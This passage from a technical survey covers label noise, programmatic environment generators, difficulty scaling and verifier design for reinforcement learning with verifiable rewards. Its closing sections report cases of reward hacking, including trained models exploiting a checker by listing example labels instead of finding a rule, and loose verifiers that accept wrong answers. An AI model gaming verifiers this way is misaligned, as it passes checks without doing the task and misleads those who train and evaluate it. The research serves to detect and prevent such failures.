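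In the grid example, suppose the model usually makes the short-sighted mistake, so five attempts answer 25, two correctly answer 24 and one answers 27. With 25 as the label, the five wrong attempts get +0.77 and the two right ones get −1.29. The next group will probably contain fewer right attempts, and once there are none, no attempt would earn a reward even if the label were corrected.

This account may not apply as well to other datasets. Shao and colleagues selected questions on which the model's most common answer was wrong, so nearly every label was active. Labels written by a different model will match the student's mistakes less often. But a free-form dataset written by a model closely related to the student could still contain many active labels, because related models share many mistakes.

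Wrong labels can also do harm without the loop. People made the errors in BIRD, and accuracy still fell. Zhu and Kang also trained on random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, which the model would rarely produce, and accuracy dropped 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. Under GRPO, the model should learn nothing from a label that no attempt matches. A likely explanation for the drop is that lucky matches are rare and so get a very large advantage. In Zhu and Kang's groups of 16, a single match gets an advantage of +3.87, so the largest updates would reinforce guesses.

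Rewarding a mistake every time is also more dangerous than rewarding it occasionally. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested verifiers that wrongly accepted replies with a particular feature, such as the word "python". When the verifier accepted these replies every time, training collapsed. At 80%, training was much slower but did not fully collapse, and at 50% it was close to normal. A stored wrong label is like the 100% case, because the verifier accepts a matching answer on every attempt.

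Some consistent errors do little harm over a short run. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 programming tasks, using either the original tests, about three per task, or a stronger set of about 105. The original tests always accepted certain incorrect programs. After 400 steps, the model trained on them was only 0.20 points behind the one trained on the stronger tests when both were given new tasks. The share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow during training, so the model apparently kept making its existing mistakes and did not learn to exploit gaps in the tests. Zhang limits the conclusion to small models and short runs.

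### Correcting labels during training

Yang and colleagues found that early in training, a model improves on questions with wrong labels almost as fast as on questions with correct ones, because what it learns from the correct labels carries over. Later, its progress on the wrongly labelled questions falls behind. Their method, online label refinement, tries to correct the labels during training, using the model's own attempts, before that happens.

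1. For the first few passes over the data, the model trains on the stored labels. After each pass, the method records the most common answer to each question and the share of attempts that gave it.
2. It fits a straight line to those shares. The answer becomes a candidate if its share is rising by more than a set amount per pass.
3. It checks that the answer is also the one that has been most common over the whole history.
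4. If both conditions hold, the answer replaces the stored label. Otherwise the label stays.

Suppose the grid question has the wrong label 25, and 24 is the most common answer over five passes, appearing in 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5 of the eight attempts in each pass. The share of attempts that answer 24 rises by about 0.06 per pass. This is above 0.05, the threshold that worked best for mathematics, so 24 replaces 25 as the label.

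Yang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B-Base with 800 mathematics questions. The inactive labels were strings the model was unlikely to write, and the active labels were wrong answers it had just produced. The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests, on which the untrained model scored 24.8%.

| Share of labels wrong | Inactive, GRPO alone | Inactive, with refinement | Active, GRPO alone | Active, with refinement |
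|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 44.9% | 38.2% | 44.0% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 44.4% | 37.0% | 38.7% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 44.9% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 38.9% | 35.0% | 37.2% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

Refinement helped in every row, and active labels were worse than inactive ones at every noise level. At 90% active labels, GRPO alone left the model worse than before training. Small differences in this table mean little. For example, the model with refinement scored higher at 50% active labels than at 30%, which is probably chance in a set of 800 questions. In a larger test with 4,000 questions and half the labels wrong, refinement added 3.6 points for active labels and 5.6 for inactive ones.

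The theory behind the method assumes that the model starts out more likely to give the right answer than the wrong label. Shao and colleagues' data breaks this assumption on essentially every question, because the wrong label is the model's most common answer, so refinement would leave the label unchanged. The method takes a vote among the student's attempts, so it can't correct a mistake that most of them make, and it works best on labels that the student can already correct.

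### Supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, every wrong label affects the model, and so does the faulty working that led to it, because training raises the probability of the stored reply whether or not the model would ever have written it. However, fine-tuning repeats each item far less often than RLVR does.

In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems and solutions in the style of GSM8K and MATH, then fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on increasingly large sets of them. The error rate fell roughly in proportion to D^−0.15 on GSM8K and D^−0.05 on MATH, where D is the number of examples. At those rates, doubling the data removes about 10% of the remaining errors on GSM8K and 3% on MATH. They assumed that the generated answers were accurate, so they can't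 separate the effect of wrong labels from that of questions that add little new information.

They next had the fine-tuned model solve the same problems and kept the solutions that reached the stored answer. Adding these raised accuracy as much as doubling the number of problems. But as they added more of them per problem, accuracy levelled off or fell, because some reached the right answer through irrelevant or incorrect steps, which training reinforced.

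The remedy was to train on failed attempts as well. For each one, Setlur and colleagues looked for the step after which the model's continuations usually ended in a wrong answer, and trained the model to avoid that step. This helped as much as using eight times the data. RLVR learns from failures similarly, since unsuccessful attempts get negative advantages. Both methods rely on the label to identify failures, so a wrong label may lead them to teach the model to avoid good steps.

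### Questions that have no answer

Training can also teach a model to guess, even when every label is correct. In an RLVR dataset where every question has an answer, a guess sometimes earns a reward and "I don't know" never does. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on about 40,000 competition problems and then gave them questions with missing or contradictory information. On one set of mathematical word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of the unanswerable questions before training and 8% afterwards, when it answered the rest confidently. The other models also declined less often after training.

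Ill-posed questions in free-form data probably make this worse, because training on their labels rewards the model for ignoring the flaw. For the plot of −325 square metres, the label "about 72 metres" rewards the model for overlooking the minus sign. Song and colleagues did not test this case, since their training questions were sound.

One remedy tested was to replace 10% of the training questions with unanswerable versions and reward the model for replying "I don't know". Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then declined 85% of the unanswerable word problems, up from 8%, and 99% of a set of unanswerable non-mathematical factual questions, up from 9%. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 90% to 85% on GSM8K and from 57% to 50% on a 40-question AMC test, but stayed at 72% on MATH-500. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly changed when 10% of the training questions were unanswerable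 and learned to decline only at 30%.

The unanswerable questions also had labelling errors. Song and colleagues had o3-mini, an OpenAI model, alter existing problems so that they no longer had an answer. They reviewed a sample by hand and found that only 87% of the changes had worked. For GPT-4o, 67% had worked, and most of the failures were questions that still had answers or were obviously broken. A program can make such questions more reliably when its solver can prove that no solution exists. For example, if the task is to order a list of jobs and two of them depend on each other, a simple check can show that no valid order exists.

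## Where the programs come from and how much variety they give

People can write the programs by hand, or a language model can write them or turn existing worked problems into code. Once a program runs, it can compute labels for millions of questions, and each additional instance takes almost no work. A new kind of problem takes more of an expert's or a model's time, so the variety of a program-first dataset depends mainly on how many different programs it uses.

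### Programs written by hand

*SynLogic* (2025) contains 35 logic tasks. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski and colleagues) has more than 100 generators, on subjects from algebra and geometry to logic and games. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) has 400 environments.

Many of the *RLVE* environments come from programming competitions. A contestant has to write a program that handles every test case, whereas the model gets one case and has to work out the output without running any code. A program written for the original problem supplies the correct answer. Zeng and colleagues compare this to teaching a child to multiply by hand, which is slower than using a calculator but is meant to develop reasoning.

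Building the environments mainly requires expert labour. DeepMath-103K, a set of about 103,000 mathematics problems, took roughly $138,000 and 127,000 GPU-hours to build. The same model scored about two points higher on average when trained on the environments than when trained on DeepMath-103K. Zeng and colleagues consider the environments far cheaper, though they say that making all 400 took substantial human effort. They tried having leading language models write environments, but found it hard to get unambiguous questions, valid and varied problems, and verifiers that could handle unusual replies.

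### Programs written by a language model

In *RESYN*, He and colleagues got better results from a language model by discarding about half of what it wrote. Their pipeline starts from about 100 keywords, such as "graph coloring" and "time scheduling". A model suggested some of them after seeing one problem from each task in two reasoning benchmarks, and people added the names of algorithms and data structures. The pipeline then has four steps.

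1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, writes eight environments for each keyword.
2. The same model judges the code. Either the verifier must work without a stored answer, or the task must be easy for a computer and hard by hand.
3. It reads sample questions at each difficulty level and looks for missing information and loopholes. An environment that fails at either judging step goes back with a list of faults, and the pipeline drops it if the revised version also fails.
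4. The model tries to solve the instances, and a statistical test removes environments whose difficulty setting has no real effect.

Of roughly 800 drafts, 418 were kept. This method uses model time instead of expert time, but the same model writes, judges and solves the questions. If it reads its own ambiguous question as it intended at one step, it will probably do so at every step.

The 418 environments represent fewer than 418 kinds of problem, because the eight attempts at each keyword tend to overlap and the keyword list contains both "topological sort" and "topological sorting". When He and colleagues grouped similar tasks, one cluster held several versions of the same interval-scheduling problem. Even so, *RESYN* was more varied than *SynLogic*. He and colleagues had a model describe 1,000 questions from each dataset, grouped similar descriptions, and computed the entropy of the groups,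 which is higher when the questions spread over many groups. *RESYN* scored 12.5 points higher at their preferred similarity threshold. Those points can't be bits, because the entropy of 1,000 items can't exceed log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, so the direction of the difference is more informative than its size.

### Existing problems turned into programs

Both of these approaches start from a task that has a known algorithm. *AdaR* (Lai, Geng and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from ordinary word problems with worked solutions. In one example, 23 of 157 students like video games, 41 like volleyball, and the rest like either hiking or painting. Twice as many like painting as like volleyball, so the number who like hiking is 157 − 23 − 41 − 82 = 11.

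A language model receives a question like this with its solution, then writes a template with variable names in place of the numbers and a short program that follows the steps of the solution. Separate code draws new numbers, fills in the template, and runs the program to get the new answer. With 183 students, 42 video-game players and 25 volleyball players, the answer becomes 183 − 42 − 25 − 50 = 66.

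The model's task is easier than in free-form generation because it translates a known solution instead of finding one, but it still has to be fairly good at this. Lai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 9,000 questions made with a 72-billion-parameter model, and it averaged 66.6% across their tests. When a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the templates and code, the average was 58.5%. Drawing four sets of numbers for each problem raised that to 63.5%, closing more than half of the gap.

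Changing only the numbers leaves the reasoning the same, but in *Synthesis by Design*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) changed the reasoning as well. They translated solutions from GSM8K and MATH into code, picked one variable, and inserted a line that alters it before the rest of the program uses it. In the hobbies problem, the inserted line might subtract 6 from the 41 volleyball players because six have given up the sport. Everything that depends on that number changes, leaving 157 − 23 − 35 − 70 = 29 hikers. A language model then rewrites the question to include the new step.

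Xu and colleagues repeated this up to three times per training problem and produced 39,000 training examples, about a third of them direct translations of the originals. Longer problems were harder for the model to put into words, so each further round yielded fewer usable questions. For GSM8K, they created each new step by adding, subtracting or multiplying by a random number, but they had a model choose the step for MATH, which covers more advanced material.

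Both methods need problems that a program can solve from start to finish. Lai and colleagues note that theorem proving would need a more sophisticated design and that their method also assumes the question contains numbers that are easy to vary.

### Choosing the inputs

A program usually assumes something about its inputs that random sampling can violate. In the hobbies problem, the gamers, volleyball players and painters must not outnumber the group. Lai and colleagues vary each number independently by up to 500% in either direction, keeping its sign and keeping whole numbers whole, so the group of 157 can become anything up to 942, the 23 gamers up to 138, and the 41 volleyball players up to 246.

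Let v be the number of gamers and b the number of volleyball players. There are 2b painters, so the three hobbies need v + 3b students, which is 69 + 369 = 438 on average and never more than 876. The group size is equally likely to be any number up to 942, so the chance that it is too small is 438/942, or about 46%. In those draws, the program would run without error and return a negative number of hikers.

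Lai and colleagues apply three checks, which they call sanity checks:

- The variables in the template must match those in the program. This check kept 67.7% of items.
- The program must run, and must give the original answer when it receives the original numbers. This kept 70.7%.
- A mathematical language model solves the new question, with the program as a guide, and its answer must match the program's. This kept 95.2%.

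If an item fails, the pipeline draws new numbers, and it drops the problem after 50 attempts. The rule-based checks take about 3 seconds per 1,000 items, and the model-based check takes 612 seconds.

Only the model-based check can catch a question that its new numbers have made impossible, such as one about choosing 20 items from a set of 10. It relies on the model giving a different answer from the program's when a question makes no sense. But the model is given the program, so it may follow the same arithmetic to the same impossible answer, such as a negative number of hikers. The check still helps, since removing it lowered the average score on four tests of unfamiliar material from 44.0% to 40.2%.

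Xu and colleagues use a cruder rule, which rejects a modified problem if any variable changes sign or a whole number becomes a fraction. This rule would discard any version with a negative number of hikers, such as the one that adds 6 volleyball players and leaves 157 − 23 − 47 − 94 = −7 hikers.

Problems whose numbers constrain each other tightly are the most likely to fail 50 times and be discarded, so the finished dataset probably contains too few of them.

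Careless sampling also affects environments that experts wrote. Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026), in *REASONING CORE*, audited two of the hand-written collections while building 50 generators of their own. They had language models review the code and attempt easy instances, then had people confirm every suspected fault. They found serious defects in the default settings of 13 of the 105 *REASONING GYM* tasks and nine *SynLogic* generators. Some of the faults lay in the solvers or scorers, but several came from the sampling:

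- In futoshiki, a number puzzle, "greater than" and "less than" signs between cells constrain the solution. The *SynLogic* generator filled a valid grid and then chose the signs at random, without looking at the numbers. Each sign had a 1/2 chance of contradicting the stored grid, so with the default four signs only 1 in 16 stored solutions fitted its own puzzle.
- A geometry task in *REASONING GYM* asks for the missing angle of a convex polygon, but the generator checked only that this angle was positive. If it drew 40°, 50° and 60° for three corners of a four-sided figure, the fourth would be 210°, which no convex polygon can have.
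- Another *REASONING GYM* task asks how many rectangles a drawing contains. The generator stored the number it had drawn, although overlapping rectangles can form additional ones.

Sileo and colleagues note that they corrected their own collection repeatedly before release, so the audit is not a ranking of the three collections. It does show that a hand-written generator can keep producing impossible questions until someone examines the instances.

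The safest remedy is to build the inputs backwards from a solution, as Saxton and colleagues did for equations in 2019. Zeng and colleagues make a sudoku by filling in a complete grid and then blanking out cells, which guarantees that a solution exists. They make an integration problem by choosing a function and differentiating it, so that function is an answer.

An instance can also be valid and teach very little. A program with separate branches for different cases needs inputs that reach all of them. Suppose a program solves two linear equations in two unknowns and has branches for pairs with one solution, no solution and infinitely many. If it draws the four coefficients at random from 1 to 9, only 209 of the 6,561 combinations, about 3%, lack a unique solution. A model trained on that data could ignore two of the three branches and rarely lose a reward. Sileo and colleagues' generator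 for equation systems therefore produces all three cases deliberately. Their generator for questions about what code returns filters out functions that always return the same value or return their input unchanged.

### Setting the difficulty

In the grid problem from *RESYN*, the five difficulty levels use grids from 3×3 to 7×7 cells, and the number of legal routes rises from 6 to 20, 70, 252 and 924. Drawing the cell values from 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 9 would work less well as a difficulty setting, because it would lengthen the additions without adding any routes.

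Zeng and colleagues defined each difficulty scale so that anyone who can solve a harder problem can also solve the easier ones. For example, a model that can sort any list of N + 1 numbers can sort a list of N by first adding one very small number to it. This guarantees that a higher level is at least as hard in principle, but it doesn't show how much harder it is for a particular model.

He and colleagues tested this by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempt instances at all five levels. They then used a one-sided Wald test to check whether the share it solved fell by more than chance could explain as the level rose. An environment with solve rates of 95%, 80%, 60%, 45% and 30% would normally pass, while one that stayed near 100% or at 0% would fail. At the 5% significance level they used, an environment where the level had no effect on the solve rate would still pass about one time in twenty.

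The test probably removes some broken environments as well, because a verifier that rejects every reply also produces a solve rate of 0%. But it measures difficulty for Claude, while He and colleagues trained the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It could therefore discard a task that Claude always solves but that Qwen would have learned from.

Yang and colleagues tested the image questions in *TRON* on one of the models they planned to train. Its average pass rate fell from 72.8% at level 0 to 59.9% at level 3, 48.0% at level 6 and 41.3% at level 9. They also checked whether the images looked different at higher levels, since a setting might change only data that the image doesn't show. They combined this check with differences between instances and between environments to grade diversity, and about 84% of the 520 environments received one of the top two grades.

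A working difficulty setting lets the trainer keep questions near the limit of a model's ability. In *RLVE*, every environment starts at level 0 and tracks the model's accuracy at the highest level in use. When accuracy reaches 90%, the next level opens, and the easiest one is dropped once the range reaches a set width. Zeng and colleagues compared this with fixed ranges on sorting and multiplication. Training stalled with only levels 0 and 1 because the model soon mastered them, while with levels 0 to 100 most problems were too hard to teach it anything. When they trained on 256 environments together, the highest level in use after 400 steps varied from 0 to 12, so no single range would have suited them all.

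Stojanovski and colleagues saw a similar benefit on a much simpler task, spelling words backwards. They started training with three-letter words and moved to longer ones whenever the model did well. The model learned faster and had better final scores than one trained on a random mix of lengths, even on the longest words.

Without such adjustment, a small model may learn nothing from many tasks. Sileo and colleagues fine-tuned a 360-million-parameter model separately on each of 95 *REASONING GYM* tasks. After 300 updates, it scored at least 0.90 out of 1 on six tasks and 0.05 or less on 45. Training on tasks where it scored in the middle range tended to improve its results on other reasoning tests the most.

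### More instances or more kinds

He et al. tested the trade-off by keeping the training set at about 16,000 items and varying the number of environments the items came from. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 65.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark with 23 types of reasoning task.

| Environments | Instances of each | Score on BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 40 | 75.2% |
| 100 | 160 | 69.9% |
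| 25 | 640 | 71.2% |

The widest mix did best by four points, but training on 25 environments gave better results than training on 100, so there was no steady gain from variety. Each mix had one training run, with environments chosen at random, and a lucky choice of 25 could easily have affected the results. The benchmark also favours the widest mix. Some of the keywords came from BIG-Bench Hard, so a larger sample of environments is more likely to include something resembling each of its 23 tasks.

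Zeng and colleagues ran a cleaner test. They set aside 50 environments for evaluation and trained four models on collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 others, each including the smaller ones. Every model scored higher on the 50 unseen environments when it was trained on more environments. The same team wrote all the environments, though, so the unseen ones may resemble the training ones more than an outside test would.

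Other studies found smaller effects in the same direction. In *Forge* (2026), which trains models on hard optimisation problems, training on ten tasks gave an average of 53.6 on unrelated tests and training on three gave 53.0, although each of the ten had 3.3 times less data. The 0.6 gap is too small to mean much. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that spreading a fixed number of problems over several environments improved results outside the training domain but slightly lowered first-attempt accuracy inside it. In *Witness* (2026), models trained on fixed levels of puzzle games also improved on new levels with the same rules, so extra levels added little and new rules seemed more useful to add.

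*AdaR* seems to contradict this. Lai and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 9,000 different word problems and another on 2,250 problems with four sets of numbers each. The second model scored 83.4% against 77.8% on tests similar to the training data, and 49.9% against 37.2% on unfamiliar material. When the researchers separately increased the amount of new numbers, phrasings and problems, new numbers helped most.

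Part of the explanation may be that the varied problems had passed the three checks, so their labels may have been cleaner. Another reason, according to Lai and colleagues, is that they drew all their additional problems from the same collection. Many of these were presumably similar to problems already in the set, whereas a new *RLVE* environment usually has different rules. A model trained on a fixed set of word problems can also learn to associate particular numbers with particular solutions, which happens much less in an environment that draws new inputs every time.

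Existing environments can be combined to make new kinds of problems. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026) joins two environments when the output of one has the same type as the input of the other. The cheapest route across the example grid costs 24, so a combined question could ask how many divisors that cost has, which is 8. The new environment needs no new solver, because the existing ones run in sequence. Training on combinations of 50 environments performed about as well as training on 300 separate ones.

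Sileo and colleagues instead build variety into each generator. Their planning generator produces the available actions and the rules for those actions as well as the starting position, and their game generator produces new games. One such program covers many problems that would otherwise need separate environments.

They also compared whole collections for supervised fine-tuning by training SmolLM3-3B on ordinary text and instruction data, with 20% of it replaced by questions from one collection at a time. Procedural Warmup, the last collection in the table, consists of abstract sequence tasks. DROP tests reading comprehension with counting and arithmetic, and LogiQA tests logical reasoning. The BIG-Bench Hard column covers only its algorithmic tasks, and the MMLU column covers subjects outside mathematics, logic and computing.

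| Added data | DROP | LogiQA | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1 | 46.8 | 43.6 | 42.9 |
| *REASONING CORE* | 41.7 | 47.8 | 45.3 | 43.6 |
| *REASONING GYM* | 39.2 | 46.7 | 40.7 | 44.2 |
| *SynLogic* | 32.5 | 47.1 | 41.6 | 42.9 |
| Procedural Warmup | 31.3 | 47.7 | 42.3 | 42.1 |

Three of the four collections lowered the BIG-Bench Hard score, so programmatic data does not always help. Having more generators does not guarantee better results either, since *REASONING CORE*'s 50 did better than *REASONING GYM*'s 105 on most measures. But cutting *REASONING GYM* to the 50 tasks that looked most useful in an earlier trial made most results worse than using all of it. Variety therefore seems to help within a collection, while differences between collections seem to depend more on design. Sileo and colleagues designed *REASONING CORE* for fine-tuning and kept its answers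 short, whereas *SynLogic* and *REASONING GYM* were built mainly for reinforcement learning. *REASONING CORE* also did better in a small reinforcement learning trial, but the trial used a single run of each collection, and Sileo and colleagues treat the result as illustrative.

### Subjects that programs do not reach

More environments don't necessarily mean broader subject matter. Lu and colleagues object that hand-written collections stop at a few hundred environments, often require reasoning similar to that in existing human-written problems, and leave out open-ended questions. Writing and composing environments automatically weakens the objection about numbers. The objection about subject matter is harder to answer, because nobody has a solver for most questions in medicine or economics.

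Some skills carry over between subjects. When Stojanovski and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on algorithmic tasks, its accuracy on their algebra tasks rose by 29 points. Transfer to outside tests was less consistent. Training on the mathematical generators added 0.5 points on GSM8K for both Qwen and a Llama model of the same size. On MATH, it added 9.7 points for Qwen and 1.1 for Llama. The large Qwen gain is somewhat suspect because a related Qwen model had gained more than 20 points on MATH-500 from rewards assigned by coin flip.

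The strongest result for programmatic variety comes from *RLVE*. Zeng and colleagues took the same heavily trained 1.5-billion-parameter model that Lu and colleagues tested and trained it on all 400 environments for about 1,100 GPU-hours. Its average over six reasoning tests rose by 3.37 points, compared with 0.49 points from continuing with the old training mix for 3,600 GPU-hours. The old mix is a weak baseline, however, because the model had already learned most of what it could from it. The experiment shows that environments can supply fresh training material, but not that they are better than any other fresh source.

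Lu and colleagues made one such comparison using multiple-choice questions. GPT-5 removes a few important steps from a textbook answer, a forum solution or a piece of code, and writes plausible wrong alternatives to the missing passage. The model being trained then has to pick the original from nine options. When they asked for the missing text without options, the 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on more than 83% of the questions, often because it solved the whole problem from scratch instead of filling the gap. With only three options, most questions were too easy because the model could eliminate the wrong options.

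Lu and colleagues' questions raised a model's score on science questions by 3.48 points, compared with 0.62 for *RLVE* and 0.13 for the old mix. All three runs used about the same computation and started from the same model, which had nearly stopped improving. *RLVE* was very effective in mathematics, where programs can easily supply answers. Lu and colleagues also built 180,000 cybersecurity questions from web pages. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on these for 100 steps raised its score by 4.44 points on three cybersecurity tests.

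With this method the answers are not computed, so if the forum solution is wrong, the label is too, and one of GPT-5's "wrong" options may be acceptable. The multiple-choice format also makes the supply of useful questions look larger than it is. Lu and colleagues report that about 70% of their questions produced both successes and failures over repeated attempts, compared with about 25% of the old mix. But a model guessing at random among nine options would be right at least once in 16 attempts on about 85% of questions. The gains on tests that are mostly not multiple choice are better evidence that the model learned something.

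## Running the program: what a computed answer guarantees

The pipeline runs a program f on an input x and stores the output a = f(x) as the label. Running the program guarantees that a is the true output of f on x, but a is the right label for a question q only if q asks for f(x).

In the grid problem, f is the dynamic-programming solver, x is the 4×4 grid and a is 24. Anyone can run the solver again and get 24. But 24 is the lowest path total only if the solver is correct, and it answers the question only if the question includes the rule about moving right or down.

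Even this narrow guarantee holds only if the program has one definite output for each input. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* includes that condition in its definition of an environment. A program that draws random numbers while solving does not meet it. When Huang and colleagues turned examples from a network library into questions, they dropped those that used random sampling or had several valid outputs. The output is also only as exact as the computer's arithmetic. For example, 0.1 + 0.2 in Python gives 0.30000000000000004.

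### The error budget

A program-first label can be wrong for three reasons. The program may not compute what its author meant it to compute, the input may break one of the problem's assumptions, or the wording may state a different problem. If none of these happens, the program has solved the intended problem and the question asks for that solution, so the label is right. A wrong label therefore needs at least one of the three, and the chance of at least one event is never more than the sum of the separate chances:

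Pr(wrong label) ≤ Pr(program error) + Pr(invalid input) + Pr(wording error)

The share of wrong labels is at most the sum of the program, input and wording error rates, whether or not the errors are independent. Suppose, using invented rates, that the program is wrong on 2% of items, the input is invalid on 1% and the wording is wrong on 3%. Then at most 6% of the labels are wrong. If the errors are independent, at least one occurs on 1 − 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.97 = 5.9% of items. A free-form writer that solves 90% of its own questions gives the other 10% a wrong label. Program-first generation is sure to produce a smaller share of wrong labels whenever its three error rates add up to less than the writer's failure rate.

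Some errors don't change the answer, so the true rate can be lower than the sum. A solver that always moves to the smaller neighbour is wrong in general, but on a 2×2 grid the two routes differ in only one cell, so the smaller neighbour is always the right choice.

The advantage of programs over free-form generation should grow as questions get harder. On a 7×7 grid, free-form generation might be right only half the time, while the solver runs the same few lines of code as on a 3×3 grid.

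Program errors also come in clusters. The widest training mix that He and colleagues tested had 400 environments with 40 instances each. If 2% of the programs were wrong on every input, eight environments would produce 320 bad items. A reviewer could find the errors by reading 400 programs instead of 16,000 solutions. But these errors are more dangerous in RLVR than scattered ones because they are consistent.

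Chaining programs quickly raises the chance of an error. The longest chains in *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* have 12 steps. If each step independently had a 1% chance of an error, 1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11.4% of those questions would contain at least one, slightly more than the free-form writer's 10%.

### When a bug leaves the label correct

Suppose the grid solver has the bug just mentioned and returns 25. If the question asks for the route with the smallest total, the label is wrong. But the wording step might instead produce a question that matches the code, asking the model to start at the top left, always step to the smaller of the cells to the right and below, and add up the cells. The correct answer to that question is 25. The question is odd and unintended, but a model that answers 25 has followed the stated rule and should be rewarded.

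The effect of a bug depends on whether the question describes the intended task or what the code actually does. In *RESYN*, one model writes the solver and the question template together, so the template describes the intended task and a bug in the solver makes the labels wrong. A model that sees only the code may describe the buggy behaviour accurately, and the label is then correct. It may instead recognise a familiar algorithm and describe the textbook version, which makes the label wrong.

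*Environment Duels* (2026) describes a game, written by Gemini 3.8 Flash, in which the stated rule for updating a temperature did not match the code for one type of move. From one random starting point, none of nine models won without a hint, and four won with a hint. The researchers looked for invalid instances by having two strong models propose winning moves and replaying those moves in the game. A successful replay shows that a player can win under the rules in the code, but not that the stated rules match the code.

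In a check of 90 environments from four starting points each, three of the 360 instances were judged invalid. Three is a minimum, because the check examined only instances that all nine models had failed, either with or without the hint. It would have missed a misstated rule that still let one model win.

### Stored answers and verifiers

Whether to compare replies with the stored output or test each one with a verifier depends on what the question asks for.

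| Question about the grid | Comparison with one stored answer | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| What does the cheapest route cost? | Works, with 24 as the answer | Solves the grid and compares the costs |
| Which route is cheapest? | Works only if no two routes tie | Checks each move, adds the cells and compares the total with 24 |
| Which route costs at most 30? | Fails, because several routes qualify | Checks each move, adds the cells and compares the total with 30 |
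| What is the average number on the cheapest route? | Needs a rule for rounding 24/7 | Accepts any value close enough to 24/7 |

Tasks with several valid answers are easy to grade incorrectly. Some tasks in *REASONING GYM* compare replies with one sampled answer even when other answers are valid. In their audit, Sileo and colleagues listed these tasks separately from the 13 with serious defects because a more general verifier could accept those answers. Until someone writes that verifier, these tasks can reject correct replies, so more than 13 tasks can misgrade a model.

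One solution is to avoid tasks with more than one correct answer. *SCALER* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) turned programming-contest problems into environments and kept only problems with a unique output that was a number, a list or a piece of text. Another solution is to check the reply by running it. One type of question in *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* gives a starting value, a final value and a shuffled set of operations, and asks for an order that turns the starting value into the final one. The verifier carries out the operations in the proposed order and accepts any order that reaches the final value.

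Even a unique answer can be written in many forms. *Checking the Checkers* reports that rule-based checkers accept 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% in general science. Four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of answers, although every answer was exactly equivalent to the reference. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) concludes that whether an answer counts as correct depends on the verifier's version as well as on the answer. It recommends that developers report the version, the rule that extracts the answer, and known faults.

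In a program-first pipeline, the author decides what the program returns and can choose answers with few equivalent forms, such as whole numbers. Even so, the grid verifier printed in *RESYN* looks for digits directly between the answer tags, so if the answer is 24, writing "24.0" or adding a stray space before the number would get no reward.

Rounding requires a tolerance, and the right tolerance depends on the task. Huang and colleagues accept physics answers within 1% of the reference by default, and allow more when the reference itself has few digits. For a reference of 1.3 × 10², the true value could be up to 5 higher or lower. A 1% tolerance would be a mistake for counting problems. The 7×7 grid has exactly 924 routes, but this tolerance would accept anything from 915 to 933. *Checking the Checkers* describes a checker that accepted off-by-one answers whenever the reference was 10,000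 or more.

The main advantage of a verifier is that checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. Zeng and colleagues include the task of finding a Hamiltonian path, a route through a network that visits every point exactly once. No known method finds such a path quickly in every large network, but a few lines of code can check that a proposed path follows existing links and visits every point once. Because the environment needs no solver, it can supply problems that its author couldn't solve.

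The grid problem doesn't have this advantage as written. A verifier can easily check that a route is legal and that its cells add up to 24, but checking that no route has a lower total requires solving the grid to find the minimum. The author could remove the solver by having the generator draw a random legal route, add up its cells and ask for any legal route whose total is no higher. This question always has at least one answer, but it may be too easy if the drawn route has a high total.

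He et al. compared verifiers with stored answers that code had computed. The trained model scored 75.2% on BIG-Bench Hard with verifiers and 74.9% with stored answers. The gap is too small to favour either method, perhaps because many of the environments, like the grid, have only one right answer.

### How verifiers go wrong

Some broken verifiers do little harm because the training algorithm in *RESYN* skips any question on which every attempt earned the same reward. A reply earns 0 if the verifier code crashes, so the algorithm skips a question whose verifier always crashes. It would also skip one whose verifier accepts everything. Sileo and colleagues found that the scorer for one *REASONING GYM* task, a true-or-false question about a simulation on a grid, converts both the reply and the reference to Python truth values. Python counts any non-empty text as true, including the word "False",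 so every non-empty reply gets full credit.

Verifiers that are wrong about only some replies are the dangerous ones. The *REASONING GYM* task on integrals uses SymPy, a mathematics library that returns an integral unchanged when it can't evaluate it, so the generator can store an unevaluated integral as the answer. The verifier checks an answer by differentiating it. Differentiating an unevaluated integral gives back the original function, so the stored integral passes even though it doesn't answer the question. A model that copied the integral from the question might also pass.

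Loose text matching causes similar problems. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) tests verifiers by fuzzing, which means feeding them many generated replies to find mistakes. One mathematics verifier accepted 83.2% of the incorrect replies because the right number appeared somewhere before the final answer, while a strict version accepted none. On the grid question, the loose verifier could accept "the cost might be 24, but I get 25". The fuzzing cases are designed to expose such mistakes, so ordinary replies would trigger them far less often, at least until training rewarded a model for doing so.

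A verifier can also run without errors and check the wrong property. *Checking the Checkers* describes a logic task in which models had to infer a general rule, but the checker tested only whether the rule gave the right labels for the listed examples. Trained models learned to list the labels instead of finding a rule. One model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

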